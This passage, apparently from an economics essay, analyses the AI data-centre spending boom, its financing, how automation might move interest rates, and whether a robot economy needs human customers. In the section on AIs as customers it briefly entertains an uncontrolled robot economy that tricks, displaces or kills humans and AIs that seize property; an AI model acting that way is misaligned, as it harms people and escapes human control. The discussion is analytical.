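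The table gives their figures for the four largest spenders. The plans for 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the cash flows come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of the companies' results. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. Microsoft's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover years that ended in June, which makes its later increase in spending look somewhat steeper than it was.

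| Company | Capital spending, 2024 | Capital spending, 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $132 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $44 billion | $65 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

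Three of the four now invest more than the cash their businesses bring in. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In the same quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Microsoft is the exception, partly because contractors delivered some of its data-centre capacity late. The companies have not been waiting for cheaper chips, even though each new generation makes the last one less valuable.

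Much of the money comes from lenders. According to the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability review, debt issued for advanced computing totaled over $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). Seven technology companies also have about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

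Some of these guarantees concern the term d in the formula for the return. 樊 describes chip designers that promise lenders a minimum resale value for the chips that smaller companies buy on credit. The designer thus takes over most of the lender's risk that cheaper successors will reduce the chips' value. If demand for computing slumped, the designer would have to pay out on these guarantees just as its own sales were falling.

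It is still uncertain whether the spending will be profitable. If data-centre equipment loses 25% of its value a year and investors require a 10% return, each dollar of equipment has to earn 35 cents a year after running costs. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent $288 billion in 2025, which would have to earn about $100 billion a year. Their combined cloud sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $157 billion higher, at an annual rate, than a year earlier, based on the growth rates that 王 gives (39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's). That may be enough, depending on running costs. But the same companies plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, which would have to earn a further $200 billion a year. This test is rough, since Amazon's spending includes warehouses and Google's cloud sales include chips. But it shows why a company whose investment doubles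 every year needs its sales to accelerate, and why Wachter and Wachter warn of bankruptcies if profits do not keep up.

Shareholders became nervous in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell by over 12% the day after it reported that its cloud sales had doubled. One analyst quoted in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) thought investors were worried about how Alphabet would pay for the build-out, not about whether customers wanted it. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% (Ya Libnan, *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*, 2026). Investors, already worried about financing and returns, feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centres.

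Companies that depend on borrowing suffered most. Shares in the small cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell 12% and 15% that day, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft fell 2–2.5% (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. It is also creating a class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026). With that much cash and control, Zuckerberg can keep building after other shareholders have lost confidence.

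The boom is good evidence that large companies will invest everything they earn, and more, when they expect a technology to transform the economy and fear that rivals will do it first. They began investing this much long before the profits were certain. The boom is weaker evidence about how long they would continue, because data centres serve an economy in which people still do most of the work, and customers need time to find uses for them. Data centres also face opposition to new sites, a risk robot factories would probably share. UBS analysts estimate that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

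Companies would depend less on outside money if returns were as high as Binder calculates. Suppose two companies each have $100 million of capital and want to double it within a year. One owns data centres that return 10%, so it needs $90 million from investors and can grow by only 10% if they refuse. The other owns robot factories that return 60%, so it needs $40 million and can still grow by 60% if investors refuse. A financial panic could therefore stop many of the first robot factories, which have no earnings yet, but it would only slow companies whose factories were already running at a high return.

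## What would happen to interest rates?

Full automation would push up the real interest rate, which is the yearly return on a loan after subtracting inflation, because companies would want to borrow more and people would be less willing to lend. A company that expected a robot factory to earn 60% a year would be willing to pay 20% or even 40% on a loan, so companies would bid against one another for savings. Meanwhile, people who expected to be much richer in ten years would have less reason to save, and some would want to borrow against their future wealth.

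The second effect could begin years before any robot factory opened, as soon as people believed they were about to become rich, whereas the first needs something to invest in. But once factories could expand freely, the return on them would largely determine the interest rate. If every factory earned a guaranteed 60%, nobody would lend for less, because they could build a factory instead, and nobody would borrow for more. People's patience would determine how much they saved, but not the rate they earned.

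### Why a safe loan could pay far less than a factory

No factory is guaranteed a 60% return. The average return on factories is the safe interest rate, which a lender receives whatever happens, plus a risk premium, the extra return that persuades people to own something that might fail. The premium could be very large in an automated economy.

Suppose an owner has a θ of 1 and holds nothing but factories. An extra dollar next year is then worth half as much to the owner if the factories have doubled in value, and ten times as much if they have lost 90%. The safe rate at which this owner would neither lend nor borrow is

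1 + safe rate = 1 / (average of 1/R)

where R is the factor by which the factories multiply the owner's wealth in a year. In each row below, the factories return 60% on average.

| What might happen within the year | Safe rate | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| The factories return 60% for certain | 60% | 0 points |
| They return 120% or nothing, with equal chances | 37.5% | 22.5 points |
| They lose 90% of their value with a 5% chance, and otherwise return 68% | −6% | 66 points |

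In the last row, the owner would accept a small loss on a loan that was certain to be repaid, because it would still be repaid after a war or a seizure had taken nearly everything else. The safe interest rate can therefore be low even when factories are extremely profitable. This requires an asset that would survive the disaster, and a government that had just seized the factories might not honour its bonds.

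Interest rates would not fully reflect the earliest profits. A $30,000 robot could at first earn almost nine times its price in a year, but few borrowers would have to pay 800% interest, because buyers would compete for robots as well as for funds and bid up the price of robots. If the interest rate were 60% and a buyer expected to earn $262,800 in the first year and then resell the robot for $25,500, the buyer would pay up to $180,000 for it. Most of the gain would go to the robot's maker rather than the lender.

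### Houses, tunnels and forests

High interest rates would raise the cost of owning long-lasting things by a much larger percentage than the cost of owning things that wear out quickly. If prices are stable, the yearly cost of owning something is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate of wear. Something that lasts a long time wears slowly, so interest makes up most of its yearly cost.

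| | Wear per year | Yearly cost per $100 of value at 3% interest | Yearly cost per $100 at 60% interest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2% | $5 | $62 | 12-fold |
| Van | 15% | $18 | $75 | 4-fold |
| Laptop | 40% | $43 | $100 | 2-fold |

A house that costs $300,000 to build would have to rent for $186,000 a year instead of $15,000. Few tenants could pay that, so builders would lose workers, steel and machinery to the robot factories until rents rose or building became cheaper. Robots might make building much cheaper. If they could put up the same house for $30,000, it would have to rent for $18,600 a year, not much more than today. Builders would also have a reason to choose lighter houses that last 20 years instead of 80.

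The price of an existing house would depend mostly on its land. A property that brings in $15,000 a year after upkeep, forever, is worth $500,000 at an interest rate of 3% and $25,000 at 60%. If rents are rising, the value is the first year's rent divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate of rents. If richer tenants competing for the same few streets pushed rents up by 50% a year, the property would be worth $150,000 even at 60% interest.

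Higher interest rates would most discourage projects that take a long time to complete. A dollar spent on a tunnel eight years before it opens has to produce $1.27 of value on opening day at an interest rate of 3%, and $43 at 60%. Foresters would cut their trees sooner, since timber that gains 5% in value a year is worth leaving to grow at an interest rate of 3% but not at 10%. Moving resources away from slow projects makes sense if the same steel and labour really would produce 43 times their value elsewhere over those eight years. It would still hurt people who depend on slow projects and cannot pay more for them.

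If investors suddenly came to expect much higher interest rates, lenders could lose a great deal even before anyone built the robots. A promise to pay $1,000 in 30 years is worth $412 today at an interest rate of 3%, but only $57 at 10%. Banks holding fixed-rate mortgages would lose, while families with those mortgages would gain.

The effect on housing depends on which interest rates rise. Lenders usually consider a house safer than a robot factory, so they would finance it at a lower rate. If factories earned 60% while the safe rate stayed near zero, landlords with reliable tenants might still borrow cheaply, and housing would then lose much less value than if all rates rose.

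### If everyone shares in the gains

The simplest models have a single typical household, which owns the factories, buys the bonds and receives all the growth. Ramsey's rule then gives the interest rate directly:

r = ρ + θg

With a discount rate of 1% and a θ of 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define a good outcome from transformative AI as 30% growth in world output. Their bad outcome is extinction, and fear of it also reduces saving and so raises interest rates. They find the same effect in models where lifetimes are finite or people cannot insure themselves against misfortune.

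For long-term bonds, the effect is smaller than the rule suggests unless people are nearly certain of rapid growth. Suppose growth will stay at 2% for ten years and may then jump to 30%. With the same preferences, this is what a 20-year bond would have to yield after inflation:

| Chance of the jump | Yield if the jump makes everyone rich | Yield if AI kills everyone instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
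| 10% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 6.5% |

If the jump never comes, the bond is as useful as ever, and that possibility supports its price. Even a 50% chance of the largest boom in history would only double the yield. The two right-hand columns are nearly identical, so we could not tell from a high yield alone whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

Chow and colleagues also tested whether growth and real rates move together. Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link, but many of them used short-term rates or had to estimate expected inflation. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Those periods overlap heavily, so there are few independent observations. The researchers found a similar link using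 professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes the June 2026 version of this work, which keeps the main argument and the cross-country evidence and also covers cases in which rates would not rise. If AI makes people less sure of their future consumption, they may save more as a precaution. Rates could also stay flat or fall if people pay little attention to the future, or if a stream of new goods keeps extra consumption valuable.

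Wachter and Wachter calculate how much uncertainty matters. Their typical household has a θ of 1 when it chooses between present and future consumption, but a separate and higher aversion to risk, set at 3 in the main case. From 2030, there is a 4% chance each year of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. There is also a 3.6% chance each year of a disaster that cuts everyone's consumption by about 14%. The effect of a boom on the household depends on how much of the economy consists of AI:

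| AI's share of output | Rise in consumption from one boom | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | – | 3.6% | 0.4 points |
| 8% | 5% | 3.8% | 0.4 points |
| 19% | 13% | 4.0% | 0.6 points |
| 39% | 29% | 4.2% | 1.0 points |
| 100% | 94% | 4.2% | 3.5 points |

The equity premium is the extra average return on shares over safe loans. The paper's headline result is that the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three. This result comes from the last row, where AI is already the entire economy. Both change less in the nearer scenarios, except that the safe rate changes at least as much when AI makes up 39% of output.

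In the last row, booms add almost four points to average yearly growth, but the safe rate rises by only half a point. Risk-averse households value bonds because they pay as much in the many years without a boom as in the few with one. If risk aversion were 1, the safe rate would rise by almost two points, and if it were 6, by less than a tenth of a point. The equity premium rises because shares do best in boom years, when their owners are already rich and need the money least.

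These booms bring long-run growth to only roughly 7% a year, so the model gives little guidance about the level of rates in a robot economy where capital doubles every two years. But the mechanism would still operate. The larger the share of growth that came in rare, unpredictable jumps, the less growth would raise the safe rate.

### If owners and workers have different futures

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, drops the assumption that everyone shares in the gains. When AI arrives in this model, it takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of the AI workers depends on its capital on that day, in proportion to

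(household's capital / average capital)^λ

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI workers depends on its capital. If λ is 0, every household gets the same number. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI workers, and at higher values the richest households get most of them. Productivity growth also rises from 1.8% to 30% a year when AI arrives, and households base their beliefs about the arrival date on published forecasts.

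With a λ of 0, one-year interest rates are about 3%. With a λ of 1, they rise to between 10% and 16% before AI arrives, and higher values of λ raise them further. Yet factories earn less in the meantime, because everyone is building up capital to secure a larger share.

Interest rates rise even though people save more, because capital comes with a claim on future AI workers and a bond does not. Suppose a machine returns 3% a year, and there is a 5% chance that AI arrives this year. If it does, each $100 of capital will bring its owner AI workers worth $200 in today's terms. The machine's expected return is then 3% plus 5% of 200%, or 13%, and nobody would lend at a lower rate. The extra saving is futile for the group, because if everyone has twice as much capital, each person's share of the AI workers is the same as before.

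The number of AI workers in this model is fixed, so households can only compete over how to divide them. The result is therefore a poor guide to a self-expanding robot economy, where latecomers could build more robots. Maresca leaves a version with expandable AI labour to future work. Households could still compete fiercely over things that nobody can multiply quickly, such as land, mineral deposits and political influence, but the effect on rates would be smaller if these were worth less than the AI workers in the model.

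A later paper by Maresca reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the equity premium grows from 6% to over 20%. Long-term bond yields also fall, but only slightly, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly.

In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. Others may lose wages without receiving any of the capital gains, so they expect to consume less even as the economy booms. They save for that future by buying safe bonds.

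Ramsey's rule shows how far apart the two groups' required returns could be. With a discount rate of 1% and a θ of 1.5, an owner who expects consumption to grow by 30% a year will not lend for less than 46%. A worker who expects consumption to shrink by 3% a year would accept any return above −3.5%. The safe rate must lie between the two, and where it falls depends on how much the owners borrow from the workers.

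Owners would have a strong incentive to borrow. With a safe rate near zero and a premium of 20 points, an owner who borrowed $100 to buy shares would gain $20 a year on average. If factories returned 60%, the gain would be $60. For the safe rate to stay near zero, something must stop owners from doing this on a large scale. They might already hold as much risk as they can tolerate, or lenders might refuse to accept robot factories as collateral. The 5% risk of near-total loss in the earlier example would be enough to deter them. Unless owners feared a risk that large, their borrowing would pull the safe rate up toward the return on factories.

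In both of Maresca's models, people try to protect themselves against losing out to richer people. In the first, households do this by buying capital instead of bonds, so interest rates rise. In the second, the people with the most to fear hold few risky assets and rely on bonds, so the safe rate falls. The safe rate would probably be higher if workers owned shares in the robot factories or expected a public income that grew with output, since they would have less reason to hoard safe assets.

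### How bonds move when AI companies release new models

Investors' expectations should already influence bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi looked for a reaction to AI news. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it, then did the same with 15 days on each side.

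Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models. The average decline exceeded a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and lasted at least six weeks. The early start is plausible because outside experts often try new models before the public does.

To see whether chance could explain the declines, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With the shorter window, and after allowing for the many bonds they examined, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With the longer window, the figure is 13%. Another test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data, gives 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

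The pattern is clearer when the releases are split into good news and bad. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, has a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell substantially only around the 17 releases where it moved closer. With random dates, the chance of such a result is 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Dropping any single release leaves the decline similar, but dropping some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

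Taken at face value, these results contradict the simplest version of Chow and colleagues' prediction, since news of faster AI progress lowered real rates. To explain that fall in a model with one typical household, the average release would have had to reduce expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points off annual growth or almost three points off the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large.

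Long-term ordinary bonds gained relative to inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation. Less fear of extinction can't explain this difference, because extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a lower risk should raise both prices in the same proportion.

The study discusses three other explanations. The first is the unequal ownership in Maresca's later model. The second is that AI makes rich households richer, and they buy more safe assets because they save more of their income. This fits poorly with stock prices, since neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose clearly more around the releases than around random dates. The third is that faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, but the price of insurance against a US default did not change consistently either.

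A decline of a tenth of a point per release is also too large to accumulate for long, since 30 permanent declines would have lowered yields by about three points. The ten-year yield instead rose over the period, so either the effects faded or other forces more than offset them. The study gives reasonable evidence that investors react to AI progress, but little evidence of what they think AI will do.

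### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen considerably since then. In early December 2026, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). In August, the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.97%, the highest since it resumed selling them in 2010 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

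Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued in January 2023 that low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds meant either that transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or that markets were badly underestimating it. Real rates have since risen to almost 3%, which weakens that argument somewhat, but AI is only one of several possible reasons for the increase.

Ordinary ten-year yields rose from about 4.3% early in 2026 to over 5.3% in October, then eased to about 5.1% (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase up to September was in real rates, not in expected inflation. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it led investors to expect faster growth. They considered inflation and government deficits more important (The News International,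 *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026).

Others put more weight on borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise in real borrowing costs across major economies to AI companies and governments selling more bonds at the same time. The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, disagrees about the companies' role and argues from US data on saving and investment that the budget deficit is the main cause.

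Yields barely moved when technology shares fell in early November (Brooks, *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026). Brooks reasoned that if AI investment had been holding yields up, they should have dropped when investors began to doubt that companies could keep building data centres. This counts against a large effect from AI borrowing, but the evidence covers only one week. Bad news for AI could also lower yields by reducing the demand for funds, while raising them by reversing whatever made them fall around model releases.

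Some of the latest movement in real yields has little to do with growth. During November, the inflation rate implied by ten-year bond prices fell from 2.36% to 2.15% as oil became cheaper, AI shares fell and central banks appeared more willing to raise rates (金融界, *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓*, 2026). Investors who were less worried about inflation sold inflation-protected bonds, which pushed up their real yields.

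Other forces pull rates down. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the demand for capital while longer lives lead people to save more for old age. With the model's parameter values, the increase in saving has the stronger effect, so the real rate falls. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make government debt safer. If AI raised US growth by two percentage points for 30 years, government debt would fall from about 120% of output to about 65%, other things equal, and the lower risk of default could reduce yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

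If ING's estimate is roughly right, AI accounts for about 0.2 points of the one-point rise in ten-year yields from early 2026 to the October peak. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, that would correspond to an extra 2% chance that AI makes a dollar nearly worthless to its owner within ten years, through enormous wealth or death, or, with a θ of 1.5, to growth about 0.13 percentage points a year faster. An economy that doubled every two years would grow by about 40% a year. Investors who thought such growth likely within the decade would accept a real yield of 3% only if they expected to be among those who lost their wages or property and needed a safe bond.

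## Can an economy keep growing when most output goes into more factories?

A factory can return 60% a year only if someone buys what it makes. Today a miner digs ore to sell to a steelmaker, who sells steel to a carmaker, who sells cars to families. Every such chain ends with a person who wants something for its own sake. If demand along the whole chain depends on that person, output cannot grow faster than people's wants for long. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this objection to predictions that the economy would double every month, asking who would be buying a car every other day.

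If output doubled every year and people kept consuming the same share of it, a household that consumes $60,000 worth of goods today would consume $61 million worth in ten years. Slower growth would only postpone the problem of consuming so much. Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* points out that growth of 30% a year would make the world 1,000 times wealthier within a generation, and is sceptical that this will happen.

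The objection combines a question about sales (who would buy all the machines?) with a question about purpose (what would the machines be for?).

### Buying a machine is also spending

A company that orders a $50,000 lathe gives producers as much business as a family that spends $50,000 on cars, and economists count both as demand.

In a hypothetical economy, owners consume 40% of output and put the other 60% into new machines. The economy has $200 of capital, with $80 in plants that make consumer goods and $120 in plants that make machines. Each year, every $2 of capital yields $1 of output beyond what is needed to replace worn-out capital.

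| Year | Total output | Consumer goods | New machines | Machines for consumer-goods plants | Machines for machine plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $40 | $60 | $24 | $36 |
| 2 | $130 | $52 | $78 | $31 | $47 |
| 3 | $169 | $68 | $101 | $41 | $61 |

In the first year, the owners of the consumer-goods plants earn $40 and the machine builders earn $60. The machine builders spend 40% of their income, or $24, on consumer goods. The plant owners invest 60% of theirs, also $24, in machines. Each group sells the rest of its output to its own members, so everything is sold. By the third year people consume 69% more than in the first, even though most output has gone into machines every year.

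In his theory of profits, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki (1971, *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy 1933-70*) considers an economy without foreign trade in which workers spend everything they earn and the government balances its budget. The owners' total profit then equals their own consumption plus their investment. When one owner orders a machine, another makes a sale, so owners as a group earn exactly what they spend. If they all stopped investing and consuming, they would earn nothing, however good their machines were. A sudden cut in owners' spending can therefore cause a slump, but a high share of investment does not by itself leave goods unsold.

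The accounts would balance even if consumption never rose. Suppose the owners keep consuming $40 a year and send every new machine to the machine plants. Output rises from $100 to $130 and then to $175, faster than before, while consumption falls to 31% and then 23% of output. Every machine is still sold. But nobody lives better than in the first year, and we cannot tell from the accounts whether anyone ever will.

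### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Economists argued about this kind of economy more than a century ago. Karl Marx divided industry into one department that makes means of production and another that makes consumer goods, and worked through examples in which both grow. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, concluded from such examples that production creates its own market. He argued that if industries expand in the right proportions, everything sells, however little people consume, and that slumps happen because the proportions go wrong.

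Tugan-Baranovsky took this idea to its extreme in a passage that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin quoted in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925). He imagined machines replacing every worker except one, who keeps the whole apparatus running. The owners cut their own consumption to accumulate faster. Coal and iron then go into producing more coal and iron, year after year, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky conceded that this might sound like nonsense, but insisted that it was true. In *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, Burlamaqui (2025) considers these ideas still relevant to automation, among other subjects.

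In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg asked whom all this production was for. She argued that it could not be for the owners, because they cannot accumulate what they consume, or for the workers, because an owner sees workers' consumption as a result of expansion and never as a reason for it. That left owners who build machines in order to build more machines, "to no purpose whatever". She also criticized the use of numerical examples, because showing that growth can continue indefinitely on paper does not prove that real owners would behave that way.

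Luxemburg also tried to show that the proportions would break down. In a version of Marx's example where machinery and materials became more important each year relative to wages, the economy ran short of means of production by 16 units in the second year, 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth, with equally large surpluses of unsold consumer goods. This argument is weaker because the surpluses come largely from the rules that fix how much each department reinvests. Owners who saw consumer goods piling up would build fewer plants to make them. They could not correct the mix at once, because a restaurant's ovens can't make lathes, but they could do it over several years.

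According to Kalecki, Luxemburg thought lasting growth was impossible without buyers outside the capitalist economy, such as less developed regions or governments. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) interprets her as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption, who thought crises arose from the imbalances that rapid accumulation creates.

Bukharin thought both sides were wrong. He argued that Luxemburg had mistaken occasional crises for a permanent impossibility, and that Tugan-Baranovsky had forgotten that machines are a stage on the way to consumer goods. When a machine shop expands, textile mills get more machines and make more cloth. If coal and iron served only to produce more coal and iron, the last worker's labor would be pointless.

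Binder's maximum growth rate, which sets consumption to zero, supports Tugan-Baranovsky on what is physically possible. Machine shops don't have to supply industries that make consumer goods, such as textile mills.

Whether such an economy has a purpose depends on what the owners do later. Suppose the owners who hold their consumption at $40 continue for ten years, then in the eleventh send all the new machines to consumer-goods plants. In year twelve they can consume about $1,770, compared with $717 for owners who had consumed 40% of output all along. The ten years of making machines to make machines would have served the people who consume in year twelve, perhaps the owners themselves. If the owners never make the switch, Luxemburg is right that such an economy has no purpose.

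It would be hard to tell from the outside which of these was happening. Luxemburg herself noted that a large and growing machinery industry isn't evidence of pointless production, because it appears wherever labour becomes more productive, and would appear even in a socialist economy planned around human needs. She quotes the Marxist Karl Kautsky on the hundreds of businesses that may contribute to a single shirt, from cotton growers to the makers of rails and steam engines.

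Kalecki thought Tugan-Baranovsky had confused what may happen with what does happen, because his theory does not explain why owners would keep investing enough to use all their equipment. But Kalecki saw nothing absurd in making coal and steel to produce more coal and steel. Owners produce for profit, and if steel is profitable they have as much reason to make it as to make bread. Kalecki considered this point Tugan-Baranovsky's lasting contribution. The profit motive explains why a single owner would build machines without thinking about final consumers, but not why the machines would stay profitable if all the owners sold machines to one another and wanted nothing else.

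### Could AIs be the customers?

One answer is that a growing economy doesn't need human customers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts with population growth. When a population grows, demand for almost every product rises, producers make more, and costs fall as they gain scale and experience. Nobody worries about who will buy the extra output. Byrnes then replaces the additional people with AIs that can do whatever people can. A critic replied that people want some things for their own sake, not just to make more money later, and asked how an AI could do the same.

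Byrnes first imagines AIs that want the same things people want, such as films, cars and smartphones. They would earn, spend and multiply like any growing population, only faster, since they need no pregnancy or childhood. Byrnes then imagines AIs that care instead about ambitious projects, such as curing cancer, building quantum computers or, in a worse case, covering the galaxy with paperclip factories, and argues that this makes no difference to growth. Jeff Bezos dreamed of rockets as a child, founded Amazon, and now puts about $2 billion a year into the space company Blue Origin. If everyone spent their money like that instead of on films and fast cars, the economy would not collapse.

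The critic thought that depended on whose money it was. People who spend their own savings on rockets, expecting nothing back, do no harm. But if every large company on the stock market announced it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would have to write down what they expected to receive, which would look like a collapse. Byrnes regarded much of this as bookkeeping. Food that a slave owner gives to slaves presumably counts as a cost of growing wheat, like fuel for a tractor. If the owner switched to a system that differed only in legal form, the same food would count as consumption and GDP would jump, though nothing real had changed.

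Byrnes is right that the machines would multiply either way. The critic's point still matters because someone must have the right to place the orders. An AI that owns nothing can spend only its owner's money, and an owner who wants a profit will not pay for a galaxy of paperclips. The AIs' own aims would add to demand only if the law let them hold property or if they had taken control of it.

A reply to the reader who asked about cars described a robot economy with no human control. It compared this economy to a computer game in which the player lands on an alien planet and builds ever larger automated factories. The native animals don't have to want the products. If they live on top of something useful, the player can trade with them, trick them, drive them out or kill them.

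The reader objected that the question assumed humans would stay in charge, and asked whether they would simply start building Dyson spheres (vast arrays of solar collectors around the Sun). The reply was that they might, since there is no limit to what people can spend on an arms race or on remaking the world to suit an ideology or a religion. The reader was unconvinced, because people who predict that output will double every month don't usually attribute the growth to projects such as building ever larger statues of a leader.

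That complaint is fair, because a forecast of decades of rapid expansion should include an explanation of who would want the results. But owners would not need such unusual motives to invest in the early years.

### What the owners might want

The most ordinary motive for saving is to consume more later. The Ramsey owner with a θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 2% saves 64% of income at a 60% return for this reason alone. This motive lasts as long as the owner values extra consumption.

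The desire for status might last longer as a motive for accumulating wealth. Doubling everyone's fortune leaves each person's rank unchanged, so people who want to be richer than their rivals are no closer to satisfied after a boom. But if nobody had any use for the output, a robot factory would be worth only what the next status-seeker would pay for it, and serious doubt about that price could destroy its owner's fortune.

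Large projects such as cathedrals and giant telescopes count as consumption here, because they use up steel and robot labour without helping to produce more of either. Someone who wants a telescope the size of a city has a reason to build factories first, just like someone who wants a feast in ten years. The telescope can be much bigger than any feast, but fast growth would catch up even with very big projects. If a project needs 1,000 times this year's output, an economy that doubles every 20 months will produce that much in a single year after about 17 years. Ideologies and arms races can keep growth going for longer because they can always give people a reason to start another project.

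AIs that own property could also want things indefinitely. The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed a 2021 report by Tom Davidson in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. In his reply, Davidson said growth of 30% a year could plausibly last longer if GDP included what AIs and robots consume, and not only what people consume.

### How soon would people have enough?

People are far from having everything they want. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, without counting any new goods. Davidson notes that world output was about $10,000 per person, while some people consume over $1 million a year. Output would have to rise 100-fold for everyone to live like them.

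The table shows how long such increases would take in an automated economy that doubles every 20 months, as Binder's does when it reinvests half its output.

| Everyone consumes as much as | Multiple of today's output | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A wealthy American (Binder) | 10 | 5.5 |
| Someone who spends $1 million a year | 100 | 11 |
| Someone who spends $10 million a year | 1,000 | 17 |
| Someone who spends $100 million a year | 10,000 | 22 |

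The time in the first row is slightly too short. If people consumed half of output instead of roughly three-quarters as they do today, output would have to grow about 15-fold to raise consumption tenfold, and the extra growth would take almost another year. Building the first automated factories would take several more years. The lower rows are rougher, because Davidson's figures are in dollars and much of what the very rich buy, such as a yacht anchored in a quiet bay, depends on things robots cannot make more of.

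The last living standard costs a thousand times as much as the first but takes only four times as long to reach. So even if Binder has badly underestimated how much people want, the error would add only years to the time needed.

Jones doubted that growth could come so easily from raising everyone to the level of the rich. Average income in the United States is around 100 times that of the poorest countries, mostly because those countries do not use technology that already exists. Economists often blame corruption, weak property rights and conflict, and Jones saw no argument that AI would solve these problems. Davidson replied that part of the gap comes from differences in skills, which AI could close directly. Either way, an unmet want does not count as demand until someone can pay for it. A family may badly need a house, but no one will build a cement plant to supply it unless the family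 or someone else can pay.

New goods could postpone the point at which people have enough. In Epoch AI's interview, Trammell describes how spending on a new product typically rises and then falls. The product is expensive at first and takes a tiny share of spending. As it gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that they spend more on it. If the price halves and sales triple, spending rises by 50%. Later they have nearly as much as they want. If the price halves again but sales rise by only a fifth, spending falls by 40%. Food has been through the whole cycle, and as people grow richer they spend their money on newer things.

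For the robot economy to keep expanding, people would also have to want new things that take a lot of material to make. Davidson mentions treatments that let people live for over 1,000 years. People might pay almost anything for such a treatment, but it could require a lot of research and very little steel. Trammell also thinks it's possible that people will have enough and will choose a safer, more stable world over faster growth.

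### Spending shifts to whatever improves slowest

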